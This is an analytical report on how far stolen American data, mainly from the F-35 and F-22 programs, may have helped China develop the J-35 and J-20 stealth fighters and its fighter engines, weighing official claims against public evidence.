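In January 2015, the German magazine Der Spiegel published slides that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency. The slides, NSA's *Chinese Exfiltrate Sensitive Military Technology* (2015), date from 2011. They give a much larger total for the stolen data, 50 terabytes, or about five times the contents of the Library of Congress.

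Some news reports said that all of this came from the F-35. Silicon Republic wrote that China had stolen 50 terabytes of secret F-35 data. *Snowden reveals that China stole plans for a new F-35 aircraft fighter* (Paganini, 2015) gave 50 terabytes as the possible F-35 loss in one paragraph and as the total amount of stolen data in another.

The slides support the broader reading, because the NSA gave the figure in a summary of a whole hacking campaign, which it called Byzantine Hades. The campaign involved at least 500 significant intrusions into Defense Department systems, and assessing the damage and rebuilding networks cost more than $100 million. Besides data on the F-35, the hackers took data on the B-2 bomber, the F-22 fighter, a space-based laser, nuclear submarines and anti-aircraft missiles. They also took aerial refueling schedules and the records of 33,000 air force officers. For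 the F-35 alone, the NSA gave only "many terabytes", according to CCAS's *CHINA-US*. That is consistent with the "several terabytes" in the Journal's report six years earlier.

Much of the 50 terabytes may have been unrelated to weapons design. CSIS's *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) lists an August 2006 theft of 10 to 20 terabytes from the Pentagon's unclassified network. That theft would make up 20 to 40 percent of the NSA's total, if the NSA included it.

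The slides' list of data types is more useful than the total they give. The table shows how each type could help another country build a stealth fighter and what its engineers would still have to do.

| Data named in the slides | Possible use | Work still to do |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and types of radar modules | Choosing the size, power supply and cooling of a radar | Making the modules and writing the software |
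| Engine schematics, with methods for cooling gases | Understanding the engine's layout and reducing its heat | Developing the alloys and manufacturing processes |
| Treatments for leading and trailing edges | Reducing radar reflections from edges | Producing the materials and applying them evenly |
| Maps of heating on the aft deck, at the rear of the aircraft | Seeing which surfaces get hot enough to need attention | Making new maps for a different engine and rear fuselage |

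The radar entry can be reconciled with the claim that data on the aircraft's sensors were kept on isolated computers. A modern fighter radar has an antenna made of many small modules that each send and receive signals. A contractor could have kept a document listing the number and type of these modules on an ordinary network, and the radar's software and detailed performance data on an isolated one. Chinese engineers who had only that document would have known roughly what kind of radar to build, but would have had to develop much of it themselves.

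### From the J-31 to the J-35

Shenyang Aircraft, a state-owned company, built the J-31. It reportedly turned to a medium-sized stealth fighter after losing the competition to build the larger J-20 to its rival Chengdu, around 2008. The first prototype flew on 31 October 2012 with two Russian engines. Its makers offered the jet for export as the FC-31 and flew it at the Zhuhai air show in 2014 to attract buyers. The Chinese armed forces had not publicly ordered any by then.

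A second prototype, longer and heavier with reshaped tails, flew in December 2016. The navy then became the main customer. Its version, the J-35, first flew in 2021 and has folding wings and a nose wheel strong enough for catapult launches from a carrier. The air force's J-35A appeared at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024. According to The Washington Times (2024), the Chinese defense ministry's website described the J-35 series as one platform with variants for both services.

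In September 2025 China flew both versions over a military parade in Beijing and released footage of J-35s taking off from the Fujian, its newest carrier. By November 2026, Honrada (2026) was referring to a J-35 fleet in *US F-35 supply-chain leaks aiding and abetting China's rival J-35*. China does not publish the number it has built, so outsiders estimate it from photographs and serial numbers.

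If Shenyang began serious work around 2008, the F-35 files taken in 2007 and 2008 could have reached its engineers early enough to influence the aircraft's layout. The C-17 files, by contrast, reached China about three years after it had approved the Y-20. Nobody has shown publicly that Shenyang received any F-35 data.

### How similar the two aircraft are

Photographs show obvious similarities between the J-35 and the F-35. Both have two tail fins that lean outward, air intakes on either side of the fuselage, internal weapons bays, and wing and tail edges that line up.

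Radar physics explains most of the resemblance between the Chinese fighters and the F-35. A radar detects an aircraft by the energy that bounces back. Surfaces that meet at right angles return a lot of energy to the radar, so designers tilt the tail fins away from the vertical. They align the edges so that the strongest reflections go in a few directions, which the pilot can try to keep pointed away from enemy radars. They put weapons inside because missiles and bombs hanging under a wing reflect radar strongly. The American F-22 had all these features before the F-35 did, and engineers could study both aircraft in photographs without using stolen data.

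The Washington Times lists several features of the J-20 and J-35 that are said to come from the F-35. One is the diverterless inlet, an air intake with a smooth bump in front of it. The bump pushes aside the slow-moving air close to the fuselage, which would disturb the engine. Older fighters do this with a gap between the intake and the fuselage, but the gap reflects more radar. Lockheed tested the bump on an F-16 in 1996, and China flew one on the JF-17, a light fighter it developed with Pakistan, in April 2006. That was before the earliest F-35 intrusion officials described to the Journal, so China did not need the files stolen in 2007 to use the bump, though it may have learned the idea from the Americans.

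The same list includes a thrust-vectoring nozzle, which steers an aircraft by turning the engine's exhaust. Only the vertical-landing version of the F-35 has a swiveling nozzle, which mainly holds the aircraft up at low speed. The J-35 cannot land vertically, so this nozzle would not be useful to it.

The list also includes a radar of the same general type as the F-35's and an electro-optical targeting system, which uses cameras and lasers under the nose to find and track targets. Stolen data may well have helped China with both. But the F-35's maker had advertised both publicly, and someone would have to look inside the Chinese versions to tell whether China's engineers had copied the parts or only the idea.

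The J-35 also differs from the F-35 in major ways. It has two engines instead of one, so Shenyang had to design a different rear fuselage, fuel system and internal structure, and could not have copied the F-35's engine bay or relied on its heat maps. The F-35's body is wide partly because the vertical-landing version carries a large fan behind the cockpit, and Lockheed wanted all three versions to share a basic layout. The J-35 has no such fan and is slimmer. A close copy would probably have kept some of the F-35's compromises.

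Nobody has published evidence that the Chinese fighters share a detail with the F-35 that neither physics nor the mission required, such as the same unusual arrangement of radar modules or the same materials in the same layers along the edges. American intelligence agencies may have found such a match and kept it secret, but no foreign engineer has publicly described the inside of a J-35.

### Twelve years of redesign

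China took 12 years to get from the J-31's first flight to the J-35A's public debut, so it is unlikely to have quickly copied the F-35. If the stolen files had contained a complete design that Shenyang could build, the company would not have needed to change the aircraft so much.

The F-35 also began as a demonstrator, the X-35, which Lockheed built to win the contract and then redesigned. This allows a rough comparison.

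| Stage | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator first flies | X-35, October 2000 | J-31, October 2012 |
| Redesigned fighter first flies | F-35, December 2006 | J-35, 2021 |
| Service begins | F-35B, July 2015 | J-35, about 2025 |
| Demonstrator to service | Nearly 15 years | About 13 years |

China was 12 years behind the United States at the first stage and about 10 at the last, so it gained roughly two years. It fell further behind during the redesign, which took about nine years in China and six in the United States. It then took about four years to get the new aircraft into service, compared with more than eight for the Americans.

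The two-year gain compares different kinds of dates. The American date is when the Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat, while the Chinese date rests on public displays. Shenyang could also draw on China's experience with the J-20, so the gain is not an estimate of the time theft saved. An American defense official told The Washington Times that the J-35 includes technology from the J-20. If stolen F-35 data improved the J-20, some of it could have reached the J-35 that way and would be even harder to trace.

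The stolen data may still have been useful even though the program slowed in its middle years, because other problems could have caused the delay. The J-31 spent several of those years without an announced military customer, a problem Shenyang could not have solved with stolen files. The navy's requirements then led to more changes, because an aircraft that lands on a carrier needs a stronger structure than one that uses a runway. China also had to replace the Russian engines with its own, which may have delayed the program more than the airframe did.

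If Shenyang did use stolen data, the most likely benefit was a better aircraft on about the same schedule. For instance, engineers who knew how Lockheed had treated the F-35's edges could have skipped some materials that didn't work and achieved a fainter radar echo by 2025 than they would have otherwise. The data could also have saved a year or two, but no public document supports a figure.

### What American officials have published

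In 2013 The Washington Post described a confidential list of more than two dozen weapons systems whose designs hackers had breached. The Defense Science Board, a panel of government and civilian experts that advises the Pentagon, compiled the list. Experts warned that the thefts could speed up China's weapons development. The board did not accuse China of stealing the designs, according to the Post's account as quoted by Common Dreams (2013). Later reports often leave this out. ABC News' *Pentagon investigates after China obtains parts from F-35 stealth fighter jet* (2026), for example, described the board's report as alleging Chinese cyberattacks.

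The claim that China put stolen F-35 technology into its own fighters comes mostly from unnamed officials. The Washington Free Beacon reported in 2014 that American intelligence agencies believed China had used the secrets to build the J-20, and that a military hacking unit in Chengdu had carried out the theft. In 2024 The Washington Times gave a similar account that also covered the J-35. According to that report, the hackers passed the data to the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, the state-owned group that makes both aircraft. The officials did not publish evidence of the transfer.

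The Snowden slides that Der Spiegel published list what the hackers took and don't mention any Chinese aircraft, although The Washington Times said that Snowden's documents had revealed the use of stolen F-35 technology in the J-20. The slides date from 2011, the year before the J-31 first flew, so they could not have shown what Shenyang eventually put into the J-35. When the slides came out, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the accusations groundless.

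The officials may still be right. An agency that had watched Chinese engineers use the files would have good reason to hide how it knew. The Free Beacon reported that in October 2009 the NSA broke into a computer system used by Chinese military hackers, so it had ways of finding out. But an outsider cannot tell whether the officials were describing intercepted messages between engineers or inferring that the files were used from the theft and the resemblance between the aircraft.

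Carl Schuster, a retired American naval intelligence officer, told The Washington Times that both Chinese fighters had benefited from 25 years of cyberespionage and open-source collection. He also thought that China's aviation industry had advanced "far beyond the days of reverse-engineering" foreign aircraft. James Lewis gave a similar explanation to a congressional commission in 2014, crediting both foreign technology and better Chinese factories. This explanation is plausible for the J-35, but it does not separate what China stole from what it learned from public sources or worked out for itself.

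### The canopy in Hong Kong

In 2026 China reportedly obtained two F-35 parts through a shipping mistake. The cockpit canopy and weapons-bay door of an Australian F-35 were on their way to the United States in late May for inspection and possible repair or disposal. Both had radar-absorbing coatings, according to Bloomberg's first account, which NDTV carried in *Unplanned Pit Stop, Diversion*.

Bloomberg reported more details on 7 October. The parts were supposed to travel to San Francisco through South Korea and Taiwan, but the shipment left Australia late, and a UPS employee sent it through Hong Kong, apparently to save time. DSV, a Danish freight company working for Lockheed, had e-mailed a warning that export rules barred the parts from certain countries. The employee missed it, possibly because DSV had sent it through a different computer system, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's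 *China obtained stealth-fighter parts after UPS worker missed warning* (2026). Chinese authorities then took the parts and had not returned them by late September.

Officials have confirmed only some of this. The Pentagon acknowledged a "shipment issue" with F-35 components and said it was trying to get them back. Australian defense minister Richard Marles acknowledged that the parts had gone to Hong Kong. The report that China has them comes from Bloomberg's anonymous sources, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. NDTV's *How A Missed Email By A UPS Worker* reports that Lockheed had nothing to add or correct when Bloomberg presented its account of the missed e-mail.

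The Pentagon called the parts "unserviceable", and Lockheed said the risk of anyone exploiting them was low. Marles said that, as he understood it, they were not sensitive. Diana Maurer, who oversees reviews of F-35 support at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, called the mistake a "big deal" and assumed that China would try to reverse engineer the canopy. The Pentagon and Lockheed were responsible for the parts, so they had reason to make the loss look small, but they also knew much more about the parts' condition than outsiders did.

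The canopy on the air force version of the F-35 is stretched acrylic with a thin, transparent outer layer of radar-absorbing material, according to Hindustan Times' *F-35 parts diverted to Hong Kong*. On some early canopies this layer degraded and peeled, which made the aircraft easier for radar to detect. If the Australian canopy was unfit to fly because of this fault, Chinese engineers could still analyze the remaining coating and perhaps learn how it fails.

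They could also measure the thickness of each layer, identify its ingredients and test how it absorbs radar at different frequencies and angles. They could learn from the weapons-bay door how Lockheed shapes the edges and seals the gaps around a moving part, which can reflect radar if it fits badly. JJ Gertler, a former military aviation analyst at the Congressional Research Service, told Politico that an adversary could use a real component to verify or refine information it already had. China might, for instance, compare the door with drawings it had stolen years earlier to check their accuracy.

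Chinese engineers would still not know what temperature Lockheed applies the coating at, or how it gets an even layer over a curved surface. They also could not work out the radar echo of a whole F-35 from two pieces, because the echo also depends on how all the other surfaces fit together. The parts contain none of the F-35's radar or flight software.

China received the parts about 18 months after it unveiled the J-35A, so they cannot explain how it developed the aircraft. They could help China with coatings for later J-35s or with ways to detect the F-35.

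More parts may be missing. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office reported that the F-35 program did not know the status of over a million lost parts, according to Honrada. They were worth more than $85 million, or about $85 each on average, so most were probably small items such as fasteners. The program had also failed to record in its property system about 17,000 parts bound for maintenance. These were worth up to $2.5 billion, or nearly $150,000 each on average, and some could reveal as much as a canopy. Gaps in the records would make a theft harder to notice, but they do not mean that China has any of the parts.

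## The J-20 fighter

The J-20, a large twin-engined aircraft made by Chengdu Aircraft, was the first stealth fighter China put into service. It first flew on 11 January 2011, while the American defense secretary, Robert Gates, was visiting Beijing. Three days earlier, Gates had told reporters that the Chinese "may be somewhat further ahead" with the aircraft than American intelligence had predicted, according to Government Executive's *As China Shows Off J-20 Stealth Fighter, A Bit of Context* (2016). CSIS noted at the time that the speed of the work also surprised aviation experts, and some immediately suspected that China had used American technology.

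American officials later supported that suspicion. At a Senate hearing in September 2015, a senator asked about Chinese fighters that resembled American ones, and Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, replied that stolen information had helped China develop weapons systems. Work was the Pentagon's second-ranking official and spoke publicly, so his statement deserves more weight than an anonymous one. But he didn't say how much time the information saved or which parts of an aircraft it went into.

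Unnamed officials were more specific, saying that hackers had passed F-35 data to the state-owned group that controls the J-20's maker. If they were right, the data at least reached a group that could have used it on the J-20.

### Where the help could have come from

Serbian air defenses shot down an American F-117 stealth aircraft in March 1999, during NATO's bombing campaign. Gilli and Gilli write that China obtained the aircraft, but China denies having any pieces of it. CSIS doubts the denial. The Serbs had kept large parts of the F-117 and owed China a favor because a Chinese unit in Belgrade was collecting NATO's radio traffic to help them. China also had experience examining wreckage. After a Chinese rocket exploded with an American satellite on board, hundreds of people searched the crash site, and the Chinese ran tests on the pieces of the satellite. China therefore probably got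 some of the F-117, but nobody has shown publicly which parts.

Chengdu's engineers would have learned little about the shape of a modern fighter from the F-117 wreckage. The F-117 first flew in 1981, and its designers used flat panels because 1970s computers could not predict how curved surfaces would reflect radar. The J-20 has smooth curves, like the F-22. Chinese engineers could have analyzed the F-117's coatings and materials, but they probably could not have recovered its flight control software. The aircraft could not taxi in a straight line without that software, which grew out of more than 20 years of work on computer-assisted flight.

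CSIS also reports that around 2001 Chinese hackers allegedly copied files on stealth from China Lake, a military research center in California. James Lewis, who wrote the CSIS article, thought these files, together with the F-117 wreckage, could have given any stealth program a significant boost. The theft came early enough to influence the J-20's basic design, but the contents of the files are not public.

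The evidence of theft is strongest for the F-35 and F-22 data. Gilli and Gilli count three intrusions into Pentagon servers, in 2007, 2009 and 2011. They put the stolen material at about 50 terabytes, including the designs and blueprints of American stealth fighters. This probably overstates what China had, since the NSA gave that total for a whole hacking campaign. Gilli and Gilli treat China's struggles with the J-20 as evidence that stolen designs are hard to use, but China might have struggled because it had only fragments of those designs.

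Su Bin's group stole pictures of a training presentation on an F-22 missile launcher, which allow a rough check for copying in the J-20. The J-20 can move a missile out of a side weapons bay on a rail and close the door behind it. The F-22's side bays do not work this way, so Chengdu did not simply copy them. The launchers in the J-20's main bay are harder to see and could be closer to the American ones.

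Russian experts taught workers at the Chinese company Shenyang to assemble the Su-27, a non-stealth Russian fighter, and to make some of its key materials. But a different company, Chengdu, builds the J-20. Some observers think Russian designers also advised on the J-20, because it resembles the MiG 1.44, a Russian prototype that flew in 2000. MiG has denied helping, and the resemblance is mostly in the general layout.

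Both aircraft have canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, which the F-22 and F-35 lack. Chengdu did not need to get the idea from Russia, since in the 1970s it had worked on the J-9, a fighter with canards that never reached production. Its next fighter with canards, the J-10, flew in 1998. CSIS notes that the J-10 originally bore a surprising resemblance to Israel's Lavi, a prototype based on the American F-16, so Chengdu may have had some foreign help with that design. In 2001 the J-10's chief designer, Song Wencong, and his colleagues published a study of a fighter layout with canards that looks much like the J-20's.

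The table grades each source by how likely China was to have it and how much it could have helped.

| Claimed source | Did China have it? | Likely value to the J-20 |
|---|---|---|
| F-117 wreckage, 1999 | Probably some of it | Small, mostly coatings and materials from an old design |
| China Lake files, about 2001 | Possibly | Unknown, though they came early enough to affect the layout |
| F-22 and F-35 data, from 2007 | Very probably, in part | Moderate, for coatings, sensors and testing more than for shape |
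| Russian advice | Yes for the Su-27, unproven for the J-20 | Small to moderate, mostly in manufacturing |
| Chengdu's own aircraft with canards | Yes | Large, for the layout and flight controls |

### Which features theft could have influenced

Data stolen in 2007 or later could have helped with only part of the J-20, because Chengdu had settled much of the design by then.

| Date | J-20 program | Reported foreign material |
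|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | Work begins | |
| 1999 | | F-117 wreckage |
| About 2001 | | China Lake files |
| 2007 | | First of three Pentagon intrusions |
| About 2008 | Chengdu's design wins the competition | Su Bin's group begins its thefts |
| 2009 | | Second intrusion |
| 2011 | First flight | Third intrusion |
| 2012 | Flight testing | Su translates the F-35's flight test plan |
| 2014 | Redesigned prototype flies | |
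| 2017 | Service entry | |

Gilli and Gilli write that the J-20 entered service in the fall of 2017, while *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?* (Newdick, 2026) gives late 2016. The earlier date may refer to the first deliveries and the later one to the official announcement.

Chengdu had to choose the positions of the wings, canards, tails and intakes before it could enter the competition. A file copied in 2007 could have influenced those choices only if someone had sorted it, translated it and got it to the designers within about a year. That is possible, but the J-20's canards suggest that the designers were following their own earlier work.

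Stolen data is more likely to have influenced features that Chengdu could still change after 2008, such as coatings, edge treatment, cooling and electronics. The prototype that flew in 2014 had visible changes from the first, including reshaped air intakes. The F-35's test plan could have helped Chengdu organize its flight tests, although the J-20 had already been flying for 16 months when Su sent the translation to one of the hackers.

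### The sensor under the nose

The J-20 feature most likely to have come from the F-35 is the targeting sensor under its nose. The F-35 has one in the same place, behind a window made of flat panes. The first two J-20 prototypes had no such window, but the one that flew in 2014 did. By then hackers had been taking F-35 data for at least seven years. The F-22 has no such sensor, so Chengdu was probably following the F-35 when it added one.

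That still does not show that it used stolen files. A sensor under the nose has a clear view ahead and down, and tilted flat panes deflect radar away from its source better than the glass ball on an ordinary targeting pod. Another team designing such a sensor for a stealth fighter could easily have arrived at the same window. Lockheed had also shown its version publicly for years, so the Chinese designers could have taken the idea from a photograph. If officials were right that the F-35's sensor data was on isolated computers, the hackers may not have had the sensor's detailed design.

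Better evidence would have to come from inside the Chinese sensor. Light from the target passes through mirrors and lenses before it reaches the detector, and engineers can arrange these in many ways. If Chinese engineers had chosen the same unusual arrangement as Lockheed, coincidence would be a poor explanation. No one has published a comparison of the two sensors' optics.

### Twenty years for each country

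Gilli and Gilli point out that the F-22 became operational in 2005, about 20 years after its program began, and that China also took about 20 years to field the J-20. They conclude that imitation saved China little time. Russia's stealthy Su-57 and China's older J-10 are useful comparisons.

| Fighter | Program began | Prototype flew | Service | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-22 (United States) | Mid-1980s | 1990 | 2005 | About 20 years |
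| J-20 (China) | Late 1990s | 2011 | 2017 | About 20 years |
| Su-57 (Russia) | 2002 | 2010 | 2020 | About 18 years |
| J-10 (China) | Mid-1980s | 1998 | About 2004 | About 18 years |

Theft could have saved China eight years if its engineers would otherwise have needed 28 years to develop the J-20, but none if they would have needed 20 anyway. We can't judge which is closer from the F-22's development time, because the two countries started from very different positions. When work on the J-20 began, China had only produced combat aircraft based on Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s, while the United States had already built the F-117. We would therefore expect China to take longer over the same task.

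The J-10 is a better guide to what Chinese engineers could do. China took about 18 years to develop it, although it was an easier aircraft to build and the Israelis had probably helped. At that pace, a stealth fighter should have taken well over 20 years, so the J-20's development does look somewhat fast. But theft is only one possible reason. By the time Chengdu designed the J-20, it had learned from the J-10 and had better computers. China was also much richer. Gilli and Gilli report that its military spending rose from $23 billion in 1991 to $228 billion in 2017.

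Some countries that started far behind never finished a fighter, even with help from foreign experts. In *Chasing the Chimera of the Indigenous Jet Fighter*, Sirrs describes how Argentina hired Kurt Tank, a leading German aircraft designer, and about 60 other Germans after the Second World War. They built five prototypes of a jet fighter and solved most of its technical problems, but in 1956 the air force chose an American aircraft instead. Egypt bought the plans and tooling for a supersonic fighter from Spain, hired its German designer, Willy Messerschmitt, and made 135 test flights before giving up in 1969. Both programs failed in large part because of financial and political problems that better drawings would not have solved, whereas China had the money and political support to finish its fighter.

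China took more than ten years to reach the J-20's first flight, compared with about five for the American F-22, but then took less than seven to put the aircraft into service, compared with 15 for the F-22. The faster second stage came after the thefts, as one would expect if the data had helped, but it also has simpler explanations. The F-22 program slowed down after the Cold War, when the United States had less need for it, and China accepted temporary engines. Anonymous Chinese sources cited by Gilli and Gilli said that China rushed the J-20 into service because of tension in the South China Sea, even though the aircraft was inferior to the F-22.

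American forecasts are not much help in judging how much stolen data sped up the J-20. In 2009 Gates said that China was projected to have no fighter of the F-22's generation by 2020, so the J-20 arrived at least three years earlier than that forecast. But in January 2011 Erickson (2011) already saw "a very real possibility" that it would be operational before 2018. The J-20 may have seemed early largely because American intelligence had underestimated the program's progress.

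Chengdu's design was chosen in about 2008 and the J-20 entered service in 2017, and most of the stolen data was available during those nine years. If the work would have taken a tenth longer without the data, the theft saved about 11 months. If it would have taken a quarter longer, the theft saved a little over two years. Both percentages are assumptions, and the second looks high because flight testing took up much of the period, as it did with the Y-20. The theft could plausibly have saved about a year or no time at all.

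### What a J-20 costs

Gilli and Gilli also compare prices. They cite an estimate by Gabe Collins and Andrew Erickson that a J-20 costs between $100 million and $120 million, put the F-22 at about $143 million, and conclude that China had a cost advantage of "just 14 to 20 percent". Their figures actually give an advantage of 16 to 30 percent, since the J-20 is $23 million cheaper than the F-22 at the high estimate and $43 million cheaper at the low one.

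A saving of 30 percent is harder to dismiss as small, but even with the right numbers, the comparison is weak evidence about theft. Both figures cover only the production of one aircraft and leave out research and development, where stolen data would save the most. China could have saved billions on research and still paid the same for each J-20, or saved nothing on research and paid less for each one because its workers earn less.

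Gates's decision to stop building the F-22 at 187 aircraft also affects the price comparison, because Cold War planners had expected 750 and aircraft usually become cheaper to make as a factory gains experience. The J-20 price is an outside estimate, and it may be for an aircraft with cheaper engines than its designers wanted. Gilli and Gilli expected the price to rise as China fixed the J-20's problems.

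### The faults critics saw in 2019

The same authors argued that features on the J-20's sides and rear made it far more visible to radar and heat sensors than the F-22. For example, the J-20 has round engine nozzles, while the F-22 has flat ones that help hide the exhaust. But the F-35 also has a round nozzle, so the J-20's nozzles don't prove that the Chinese failed to understand American technology.

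Critics called the J-20's canards a sign of poor design because they add to the radar echo from the front, and warned that designers can do little about a poor layout once they have adopted it. Canards do increase the echo, but they also add lift and agility, which is valuable if the aircraft's engines are weaker than planned. The flight control software can limit the increase by holding the canards still and in line with the wings when the pilot needs to avoid detection. How well the J-20 does this is not public.

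Gilli and Gilli's criticism of the software was more speculative. Chinese media had reported problems with the J-20's flight controls. They reasoned that software for radar and for combining data from several sensors is much harder to write, so China had probably not mastered that either. This is a fair guess, but China might have put more effort into the sensors than into the flight controls, and Gilli and Gilli had little direct information about the J-20's radar.

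The political scientist Robert Farley objected that Gilli and Gilli were using too high a standard. China might be behind the United States in stealth, he said, but it was ahead of everyone else. Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the United States was still unrivaled. Farley's point matters for estimating what theft achieved, because an aircraft can be worse than the F-22 and still be much better than what China would have built without help.

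By 2026 the J-20 was flying with 14 frontline units, so Gilli and Gilli's 2019 description of it as not yet fully operational is out of date. *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the upgraded J-20A, which appeared in prototype form in late 2022, has a slightly higher cockpit, a deeper spine behind it, and a modified nose and intakes. Chengdu has also developed a two-seat version, the J-20S.

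The J-20A keeps the J-20's canards, but observers have speculated that it has a better radar, and some prototypes had a darker finish that may be an improved radar-absorbing coating. However, the two J-20As Newdick identified at a rehearsal for the Zhuhai air show in December 2026 had the older finish and the older type of Chinese engine. In *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A, J-20S*, Li (2026) reports that a Chinese military commentator praised the new sensors and aerodynamics, though state media have a strong incentive to flatter the aircraft.

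Outsiders cannot tell from any of this how hard the J-20 is to detect; that would take radar measurements or combat. In 2022 General Kenneth Wilsbach, who commanded American air forces in the Pacific, said it was not "anything to lose a lot of sleep over", but added that his service had had only a limited opportunity to assess it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Says Chinese Air Force Nipping at USAF's Heels* reports that in 2024 the Pentagon considered China's air force very good and improving quickly, though not yet a match for the American one in air combat. *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (Gargagliano, 2025) argues that Chinese stealth is still unproven.

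### The fleet in 2026

China had built about 50 J-20s by the end of 2019. Estimates have risen quickly since then, and most rely on serial numbers or satellite photographs because China does not publish a total.

| Date | Estimate |
|---|---|
| End of 2019 | About 50 built |
| Early 2023 | At least 150 in frontline service |
| Mid-2024 | About 195 in service |
| Late 2025 | About 300 in service, with 120 more a year |
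| Mid-2026 | About 500 delivered |

The last two estimates are hard to reconcile. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, made the 2025 estimate, and Andreas Rupprecht, a specialist in Chinese military aircraft, made the 2026 one. If China had 300 J-20s in late 2025 and built 120 a year, it would have had only about 380 by mid-2026. The institute said that many finished aircraft had not yet reached their units, which would explain some of the difference. Production may also have sped up, or one of the estimates may be wrong. A fleet of 400 to 500 is a reasonable guess.

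That is more than twice the American fleet of 185 F-22s, though the United States also has hundreds of F-35s. Rupprecht thinks four of the 14 frontline units have received the J-20A. The institute expects about 1,000 J-20s of all versions by 2030.

Stolen designs probably had little to do with this growth. In 2011 Erickson wrote that China had the money to build J-20s quickly if it could master jet engines, and the large increase came after it began fitting Chinese-made engines. China also had to train workers and equip factories to make stealthy surfaces accurately hundreds of times. Stolen manufacturing data could have helped with some of this, but no public evidence shows that China had such data for a complete fighter.

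The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), the latest American government assessment, adds little about the J-20. FlightGlobal notes that it offers general updates on Chinese military aircraft but few specifics. The report does cover two newer Chinese fighters, which first flew in December 2024 and could be operational by 2035. When they flew, the United States had not shown a comparable aircraft in public, so their designers could not study photographs of a finished American counterpart, as Chengdu's could when designing the J-20. Hackers could still have stolen data on secret American prototypes.

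## Chinese fighter engines

Before China could make a reliable modern fighter engine, it licensed a British engine in the 1970s, bought large numbers of Russian engines and took foreign engines apart. Chinese hackers also appear to have copied engine schematics from the F-35 program. Yet *Jet Engine Development in China* (Collins and Erickson, 2011) noted that Lin Zuoming, the head of the state-owned Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), still considered engines a glaring weakness in April 2011. By the end of 2026 almost all new Chinese fighters had Chinese engines.

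### Why drawings are not enough

A turbofan draws in air with a fan, squeezes it in a compressor and burns fuel in that air. The hot gas drives a turbine, a set of bladed wheels that turns the fan and compressor. Hotter gas lets an engine of the same size produce more thrust, and in a modern fighter the gas reaching the turbine is hotter than the melting point of the blades.

Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and under heat and load it slowly stretches and cracks along the boundaries between them. Engine makers avoid this by casting each of the hottest blades as a single crystal. They pour molten nickel alloy into a ceramic mold, then draw the mold slowly out of the furnace so the metal hardens from one end to the other. A narrow spiral at the base lets only one crystal through, and it grows to fill the mold. A ceramic core leaves passages inside the blade, and cooler air flows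 through them and out of tiny holes, forming a protective film over the surface. A thin ceramic coating keeps out more of the heat.

A stolen drawing can show the shape of a turbine blade's cooling passages, and a chemist with a single blade can identify the alloy and the coating. Neither reveals how fast to withdraw the mold or how to stop the core from shifting as metal flows around it. A small error in either can form extra crystals or leave a wall too thin, and the blade has to be scrapped. Foundries find the right settings largely by ruining batches and cutting up the blades. Even a stolen list of settings might not work in a different furnace.

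The parts must also fit together very closely. Gilli and Gilli cite a finding that a variation of a tenth of a millimeter around a rotating part can significantly affect how an engine works. Collins and Erickson write that one engine contains 400 to 500 blades, so a factory has to achieve this precision over and over.

Anyone who copies an engine from stolen original drawings also copies its design mistakes, some of which appear only after pilots have flown with the engine for years. The American company Pratt & Whitney designed the F100, the engine of the F-15 fighter, on the assumption that time at the highest temperatures would cause the most wear. But F-15 pilots kept opening and closing the throttle, and each change heated or cooled the parts. The company had planned for 1,765 full throttle changes over an engine's life, but pilots were making them at a rate of 10,360, and the engines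 lasted over 30 percent less time than expected.

Even with a license, which comes with drawings and training, China was slow to produce an engine of its own. It bought the right to make the Rolls-Royce Spey in 1975 and assembled some within a few years, but did not certify a fully Chinese-made version until about 2003. Problems with the aircraft meant to use the engine caused part of the delay.

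### The WS-10 and the J-11B

In the 1990s Russia licensed China to assemble 200 Su-27 fighters from Russian kits. According to a December 2010 Washington Post article, *Military strength eludes China, which looks overseas for arms*, China canceled the deal after receiving 105, and in 2004 the Russians were furious to discover that it had copied the aircraft. The copy, the J-11B, was supposed to use a Chinese engine, the WS-10, instead of the Su-27's AL-31F.

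It is unclear how much of the WS-10 is a copy. The National Interest's *China Stole This Fighter From Russia* reports that some people consider it an attempted clone of the AL-31F. Others think it is a Chinese design with elements of the CFM56, an airliner engine that China acquired in the 1980s. The CFM56 could serve as a model for a military engine because its central section has much in common with the engine of the American B-1B bomber. 19FortyFive, a defense website, says that China's aerospace industry has acknowledged drawing on the AL-31's technical and maintenance documents. Both accounts could be right, since China had bought both engines and could have combined ideas from them.

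The best-known figure for the early WS-10 is 30 hours between overhauls, compared with 400 for the Russian engine. Gilli and Gilli repeat it, but it seems to come from the Post article, which described a worse problem. Russian and Chinese experts told the newspaper that the WS-10 would routinely "conk out" after 30 hours, while the Russian engine needed refurbishing after 400. The article did not name these experts, and the Russian ones might have wanted to disparage a competitor to their country's engine. But China was still ordering Russian engines for the J-11B, which suggests that its own really were poor.

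The problems with Chinese fighter engines were mostly in the factories, where better drawings would not have fixed them. According to StrategyPage's *Procurement* (2020), many Chinese engineers thought the WS-10 was a better design than the AL-31F, but their suppliers could not make key components well enough. Collins and Erickson also blamed quality control, which they thought was slipping as production grew. Chinese officials admitted only that they could not build enough engines for all their new aircraft, but StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2014) argued that persistent reliability problems caused the shortage.

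The Korea Times (2016) reported that AVIC said it built more than 400 WS-10s in 2015, enough for 200 twin-engined J-11s. That was evidence of a working production line but not of a good engine, because an air force needs more engines if they wear out quickly. 50SkyShades' *Not Top Gun yet China struggles with warplane engine technology* quotes a source as saying that engineers were trying to improve the WS-10, "but reliability is a major problem".

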